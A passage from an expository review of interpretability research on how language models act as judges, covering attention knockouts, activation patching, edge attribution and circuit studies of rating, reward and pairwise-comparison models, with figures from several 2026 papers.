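Gandikota and colleagues later searched for such heads by measuring their effects instead of their attention. On the task with letters in panels, they copied each head's queries from one run into another and checked whether the answer moved to a different panel. The best 32 heads moved it in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the 100 heads chosen from attention maps. Those 100 included 23 of the best 32. Choosing heads from attention maps had therefore identified most of the important ones, along with many that weren't needed for this task.

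Their study also tests when a model makes a choice. The model had to list the letters in all panels with a given shape, from left to right. From a certain layer through the last, the researchers hid the next matching panel from all text tokens. This should make the model skip to the following matching panel and name its letter only if it hasn't chosen yet.

| Panel hidden from | Model skips to the following match |
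|---|---|
| The first layer | 84.8% |
| Layer 20 | 72.2% |
| Layer 21 | 37.4% |
| Layer 25 | 2.8% |

The model therefore makes the choice mainly between layers 20 and 25. This result is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy because the model gave the predicted wrong answer, the next matching panel, 84.8% of the time. Damage to the model would cause errors, but it would be unlikely to produce this particular one so often.

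### A test for the judge of two summaries

The same methods can test whether a judge model compares two summaries, and where in the model it does so. The judge should answer immediately, because written reasoning would add more routes for information to pass between the summaries and the answer. It should also use full attention in every layer, because blocking attention can't stop information that passes through the running memory of a model such as Qwen3.5-9B.

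The test needs items that no separable scorer can solve. Suppose the article reports a court ruling and a fine, and each summary mentions only one of them. The instruction is to choose B if it reports something that A leaves out, and otherwise to choose A. The four combinations have these right answers:

| | B mentions the ruling | B mentions the fine |
|---|---|---|
| A mentions the ruling | A | B |
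| A mentions the fine | B | A |

If each summary had a fixed merit, the version of A with the ruling would need more merit than the version with the fine to give the correct verdicts in the first column, and less to give those in the second. A bonus for the first position doesn't resolve this contradiction, because it raises both versions of A equally. Separable scoring can get three of the four combinations right but never all four, so an item counts as solved only if all four verdicts are correct. The judge has to solve most items before any attention is blocked, because otherwise there is no comparison to locate.

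In the ordinary items, the judge must pick the summary with fewer errors. B always contains one false statement, and A contains either none or two. The judge can assess each summary without comparing it to the other, but it still needs information about A to choose, since B alone doesn't reveal the answer. All versions of a summary should have the same number of tokens.

The first knockout stops B's tokens from attending to A's. B's heading has to count as part of B, and the line break after A as part of A, or they could pass on A's content. The second knockout stops the closing line from attending to A. It has to cover all three tokens of "Better summary:", because blocking only the final colon would let the word "summary" pass on what it had read. The hypotheses predict different results:

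| Hypothesis | A blocked from B's tokens | A blocked from the closing line |
|---|---|---|
| Separable scoring | Ordinary items unchanged; relational items unsolved even before blocking | Ordinary items fall to chance |
| The closing line compares the contents | Both kinds unchanged | Both kinds fail |
| B's tokens make the comparison | Relational items fail; ordinary items may not change | Relational items unchanged; ordinary items fail unless B's tokens also carry A's rating |
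| Either route is enough | Both kinds unchanged | Both kinds unchanged |

Applying both knockouts in all layers tests whether the code blocks attention correctly. No information about A can then reach the verdict, so replacing A with another summary of the same length must leave the logits unchanged. If they change, the code has left a token unblocked.

Each knockout needs a control of equal size. With 80 tokens per summary, the first knockout cuts 6,400 links per head in each layer, and the second cuts 240. The control cuts the same number of links to an 80-token stretch of the article that doesn't mention the ruling, the fine, or anything the ordinary items ask about. The best stretches receive about as much attention as A, because cutting links that carry hardly any attention is a weak test. Repeating the control with many stretches shows how much the verdict changes from damage alone.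 If relational items fail no more often under the knockout than under these controls, the knockout provides no evidence that the model compares the summaries.

To find which layers are involved, the researcher first blocks attention in four layers at a time, then in every layer from a chosen one to the last. If the comparison happens at B's tokens, the judge should fail the relational items when those tokens can't attend to A in any layer. It should begin to solve them again when the block starts late enough for the necessary information from A to have reached B's tokens. Repeating the sweep with attention from the closing line to A blocked shows by which layer the closing line has received the information it uses from A.

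A positive result justifies one more experiment, which replaces A's content instead of removing it. The judge reads a prompt in which both summaries mention the ruling, so the right answer is A. When B's tokens attend to summary A, they use keys and values from another run, in which A mentions the fine. The closing line still uses the original ones. The verdict should change to B if the comparison happens at B's tokens and stay at A if it happens at the closing line.

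## What do circuit studies of judging models find?

Attention knockout can show that a verdict depends on information passing from one text to another, but not what the model does with that information. Researchers try to find that out by studying circuits. A circuit is a small set of heads and MLPs, and the connections between them, that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. In 2026, several groups looked for circuits and similar internal mechanisms in models that judge texts. Most had the model score one text at a time, so their results reveal more about how a model arrives at a rating than about how it compares candidates.

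### Patching and edge attribution

Activation patching needs a clean run and a corrupted run. For example, the clean prompt may contain an accurate summary, and the corrupted prompt may contain the same summary with a wrong name. The researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces one internal value, such as the output of one MLP, with its value from the clean run. If the rating moves back towards the clean one, that value carries information that the rating depends on.

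The usual measure is the normalised effect

effect = (X_patched − X_corrupted) / (X_clean − X_corrupted)

where X is a number computed from the model's output. For a judge that rates from 1 to 5, X can be the expected rating, which is the sum of each rating times its probability. If the judge gives probability 0.5 to a rating of 5, 0.3 to 4 and 0.2 to 3, the expected rating is 4.3. Suppose the wrong name lowers it to 2.8, and patching one MLP raises it to 3.4. The effect is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, so this MLP's output restores 40% of the loss.

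An effect can also be negative or greater than 1, and the effects of different components don't have to add up to 1, because patching one component changes the input to those after it. The measure becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted ratings are nearly equal, since a tiny shift then registers as a large effect. Researchers usually discard such pairs.

Patching every connection separately takes too long. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) counted about 1.46 million possible connections for one task in Gemma-3-12B. They used edge attribution, which estimates all the effects for a pair of prompts from one forward and backward sweep. It multiplies the change in what one component sends by the gradient at the component that receives it. When an attention head carries information from token i to token j,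 the estimate is, apart from its sign,

score = Aⱼᵢ × (Vᵢ,clean − Vᵢ,corrupted) · ∇Zⱼ

where Aⱼᵢ is the attention weight, Vᵢ is the value vector, and ∇Zⱼ is the gradient of the expected rating with respect to the head's output at token j. An attention map shows only the first factor. If a link has an attention weight of 0.5 and the rest of the product is 0.02, its score is 0.01. A link with a weight of only 0.1 scores 0.06 if the rest is 0.6.

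The estimate assumes that the rating changes in proportion to the value vector, which is only roughly true. It also holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses the effect of a head attending to different tokens in the two runs.

### A shared evaluator made mostly of MLPs

Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits in five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Each model rated from 1 to 5 how grammatical a sentence was, how consistent a hypothesis was with a premise, how similar two sentences were, how helpful an answer was, and how positive a review was. The clean and corrupted prompts contained different items with opposite labels, such as a five-star and a one-star review.

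The researchers started from the corrupted run and restored the highest-ranked connections to their clean values. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. Restoring random connections recovered almost nothing. The exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and reviews, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama-3.1-8B on the premise-and-hypothesis task, where recovery was slower, and on reviews, where it peaked at about 40%.

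A small circuit doesn't necessarily mean the judgment is simple. In Gemma-3-27B, five connections were enough to restore the helpfulness rating, and the important ones were in deep layers. The vectors there may already contain the finished rating, and copying them would then restore the output regardless of where the model computed the rating.

To separate judging from writing the answer, Feldhus and colleagues also traced the circuit for each task using a question that calls for a word, such as "Is this review positive?" They call the parts that appear in both circuits the Latent Evaluator and the parts that appear in only one the Task Formatters. In their account, the Latent Evaluator, in the mid-to-late layers, computes how good the item is, and the Task Formatters, typically heads in late layers, turn the result into "4" or "Yes". They offer this account to explain why a model's verdict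 can change with the answer format. For instance, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

The table shows what the evaluator consists of when it includes only parts shared by the grammar, premise and similarity tasks.

| Model | Attention heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 9 |
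| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 3 |

Since attention maps don't show what MLPs do, a map would miss the shared evaluator completely in three of the five models.

These counts may exaggerate the importance of MLPs. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 MLPs and 1,024 attention heads, so each layer's MLP counts as one component while its attention counts as 32. An MLP is therefore more likely to appear in every circuit, even if it does different work in each. The MLPs also depend on attention to bring them information from other tokens. If different heads do this in different tasks, none of them will be among the components that the circuits share.

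The order of the heads doesn't fit the two-stage account well either. In Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuit, the three shared heads are in the model's last three layers, 45 to 47. Eight of the nine heads that appear only in the rating circuit are in layers 6 to 26. Feldhus and colleagues note that the shared heads differ from the others in function rather than depth.

To test whether the evaluator is specific to judging, the researchers set its output to zero and gave the models knowledge tests. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 76% to 47%, but disabling an equally large random set of parts lowered it to 22%. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after disabling random parts, so its evaluator also matters for recalling facts or choosing answers.

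Removing connections within the evaluator made the ratings collapse, but the experiment removed them by replacing their values with those from corrupted prompts. Those prompts contain items with the opposite label, so the replacement both removes information and pushes the rating in the wrong direction. This makes it hard to compare the damage to judging with the damage to knowledge.

In a more direct test, researchers copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt with a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that the model normally answers "No". If the activations carry the judgment, the answer should become "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and in 66% on reviews. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in 97% of cases on sentence similarity but in no more than about 5% on any other task. Llama-3.1-8B's answers never changed on reviews.

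Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters, though they accept that the evaluator's activations might depend on the format. Another of their experiments makes this second explanation plausible. They computed the average change in the evaluator's activations from low-rated to high-rated sentences in the grammar task. Adding that change raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating of premises and hypotheses from 2.75 to 4.94. But a change computed from yes-or-no answers about similarity did not raise its similarity ratings. The evaluator's activations may therefore partly encode a high number rather than a favourable judgment.

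None of the prompts contains rival candidates. The similarity task comes closest, and its circuit in Gemma-3-12B has ten shared heads instead of three. Feldhus and colleagues describe one of them, in layer 20, as detecting words in the second sentence that differ in meaning from the first. But the same head is also in the grammar circuit, where it passes information from the only sentence to the instruction, so it may do much the same in both tasks. Rating sentence similarity also requires relating the two sentences, whereas a judge can choose between two summaries by rating each one separately.

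### Rating summaries with planted errors

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied how two models built for evaluation, Themis (based on Llama-3-8B) and Prometheus (based on Mistral-7B), rate summaries of news articles. Each model has 32 layers of 32 attention heads. The researchers used GPT-4o to plant one error in each summary. Four kinds of error affected readability, such as misspellings and wrong tenses, and four affected content, such as swapped names and numbers.

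Vasava and Jiang used patching to trace the error through the model. At the altered word, restoring the output of the MLPs in the first six layers had the largest effect. At the final token of Themis's prompt, restoring the attention output mattered mainly in layers 13 to 15. Restoring the MLP output there mattered mostly from layer 15 up, where the average effect was 0.151, compared with 0.010 in the layers below. They conclude that attention first compares the texts and carries the result to the final token, and the upper MLPs then turn it into a rating.

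They also followed the rating with the logit lens, which treats the vector after each layer as if it were the model's final output and converts it into probabilities for the next token. In Themis, the five ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22. The steepest rise came at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, whatever the error. These layers were the same for a second collection of news articles with much shorter summaries.

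In a third experiment, Vasava and Jiang disabled each model's 1,024 heads one at a time. In Themis, layers 10 and 11 contained 30% of the heads with a noticeable effect, almost five times as many as an even spread would give. Some of these heads pushed the rating towards the faulty summary's rating, and others pushed it back. Vasava and Jiang say this narrow band of layers implements the verdict, but 70% of the influential heads were elsewhere. Disabling one head at a time can also miss heads whose role other heads can take over.

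Training as a judge appears to have sharpened the division between attention and MLPs. In the original Llama-3-8B, attention to the final token mattered at about the same depth as in Themis, but the MLPs below layer 15 had an average effect of 0.056, compared with 0.010 in Themis. A general chatbot used as a judge may therefore have less distinct stages than Themis.

The evidence that attention compares the summary with the article is weaker. The experiments show that information about the error reaches the final token, but none blocked attention from the summary to the article. A judge might detect a swapped name just because it is implausible in the sentence. Changing the name in the article but not in the summary would be a better test, because only a judge that uses the article could then detect the mismatch.

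The results also cover only errors that the judges noticed, because Vasava and Jiang discarded pairs whose ratings hardly differed. They kept 25% to 40% of the pairs with readability errors and 50% to 70% of those with content errors.

### Directions that carry bias

Cues unrelated to an answer's quality can change the rating a model gives it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models score single answers from 1 to 10 and added such cues, for example a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Across nine benchmarks, notes of this kind lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points.

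For answers whose scores had shifted a lot, the researchers compared the final token's vector with and without the cue. The cue moved the vector in a characteristic direction, which was clearer in deeper layers. Adding this direction to the vector for an unaltered answer lowered the score, and subtracting it from the vector for a biased answer brought the score back up. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect.

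These directions might simply encode a low score, since Xu and colleagues estimated them from answers whose scores had changed. To check this, they used the direction for one bias to imitate another. The effect was at most about half as large as with the matching direction, but several times larger than with a random one. The biases therefore seem to share a component, possibly a general push towards a lower score, but each also has its own. Xu and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the score, not that biased scores normally arise through them alone.

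An attention map could show strong attention to the note about reviewers, but not whether the note lowers the score.

### Reward models

A reward model with a scalar head has a simpler output, so its score can be broken down exactly. The reward is w · h + b, where h is the final vector, w holds the head's weights and b is a constant. Because h is the sum of everything the layers have added to the residual stream, each attention sublayer and MLP makes a definite contribution to the reward. (The breakdown treats the final normalisation as part of w.) *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) computed these contributions for two open reward models with eight billion parameters, Skywork and ArmoRM.

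The contributions pointed to the end of the model. In every set of 200 answer pairs, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of them. In Skywork, the last three MLPs dominated. But when Nadaf swapped each part's activations between a better and a worse answer, the ranking was completely different. These are the top three parts for helpfulness in Skywork, with figures in the model's reward units:

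| Rank | By contribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP in layer 31 (5.60) | MLP in layer 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP in layer 30 (1.90) | MLP in layer 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP in layer 29 (0.91) | Attention in layer 0 (6.09) |

The largest patching effects for correctness were in the attention sublayers of layers 9, 11 and 14. Across all 64 parts, the rank correlation between a part's contribution and its patching effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. The interventions therefore don't support the conclusion that the last three MLPs do the judging.

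They don't show that the first layers do it either. The patch replaced a part's activations across the entire text. In layer 0, these represent little more than the words themselves, so swapping them is close to swapping the answers. The effect of 30.31 is also far larger than the average reward difference of 6.4 between better and worse answers in this set, so the patch may have disrupted the model. Each comparison used just one pair of answers, so the exact correlations mean little.

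### Judges that read two answers

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) is the most relevant study for comparison because many of its prompts contain two answers. It includes interventions on 41 open judges. Here too, a part's direct contribution was a poor guide to the effect of disabling it, with a correlation of only 0.31. For the bias the study analysed, 82% of the effect passed through other parts before reaching the output, and MLPs carried more of this indirect effect than attention did.

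Mukherjee and Sitaram patched values from another run into the vector at the score position, at different depths. The verdict first flipped reliably at a median depth of 58%, but it wasn't readable with the logit lens until 91%. In a 32-layer model, those depths would be around layers 19 and 29. The figures are approximate because the patching covered only ten depths and a few pairs per judge. When the judges rated single answers, the decision came at 90% to 100% depth.

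By 58% of the way through the layers, the score position contains enough information to determine which answer wins. That information could be two separate ratings, a completed comparison, or details of both answers that the model hasn't compared yet. Patching would flip the verdict in all three cases, so the result doesn't distinguish separable scoring from relational comparison. It also doesn't show whether the second answer's tokens already contained information from the first.

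Some heads affected the verdict at least partly by favoring an answer for its position, though an attention map might show them attending to both answers. Disabling a small group of these heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads.

The study also shows that a judge can contain information about the better answer without using it in its verdict. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal vectors agreed 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish information that a classifier can extract, information that can change the verdict, and information that the judge actually used. They claim to have shown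 only the first two.

### What this means for early and late layers

*Beyond the Surface: Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge Alignment with Human via Internal Representations* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings taken from middle-to-upper layers often agreed better with human ratings than those from the last layer did. Its method, LAGER, combines the logits for the possible scores from all layers and computes an expected score. On three benchmarks where models score one text at a time, LAGER improved on the best alternative by up to 7.5%.

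Mukherjee and Sitaram found no such advantage in two other sets of single-answer ratings. An earlier layer beat the last one for only about half of the judges, as expected by chance. They note that the two studies used different data and different ways of reading the layers. Where the advantage does exist, a middle layer may contain a good assessment that later layers change or only partly use, so the advantage doesn't mean that the judge's score is settled in that layer.

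The results for Themis support a loose version of the early/late reading. Information about an error reaches the final token in the middle layers, and the rating appears near the last layer. This evidence comes from patching, so it is stronger than a similar pattern on an attention map would be. But MLPs seem to do most of the computation in the upper layers, and disabling single heads there had almost no effect, so strong late-layer attention to the summaries would be a poor guide to how such a judge reaches its rating.

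A rating may be fixed well before it becomes readable. In the judges that read two answers, patching could flip the verdict about a third of the model's depth earlier than the logit lens could read it. The steep rise at layer 26 in Themis may therefore show where the model puts its rating into words, and the rating could have been fixed in an earlier layer. None of these studies identifies a middle stage in which a model compares one candidate with another.

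### Several circuits for one behaviour

Different methods can find different circuits for the same task. Feldhus and colleagues repeated their analysis in two models with another way of computing gradients. On average, 42% of the connections found by either method were in both circuits. They also tried ACDC, an older method that tests each connection with a separate run. On a sample of ten pairs, its overlap with their original method was only 2% to 3% for connections and 16% to 31% for heads and MLPs. These overlaps are larger than chance would produce, but several quite different circuits might still each account for the ratings.

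Even the same method can find different circuits when applied to different data. In Gemma-3-27B, circuits traced from two halves of the premise-and-hypothesis data shared only 31% of their connections. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that larger models have several equivalent routes to the same rating. If so, finding one circuit without attention between the two texts wouldn't rule out another that uses such attention.

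The detailed circuits come from open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which are small compared with the strongest current ones. The models studied also gave their ratings immediately, which Prometheus did reliably only with five worked examples in its prompt. When a judge writes out its reasoning first, the circuit behind an immediate rating may contribute little to the score.
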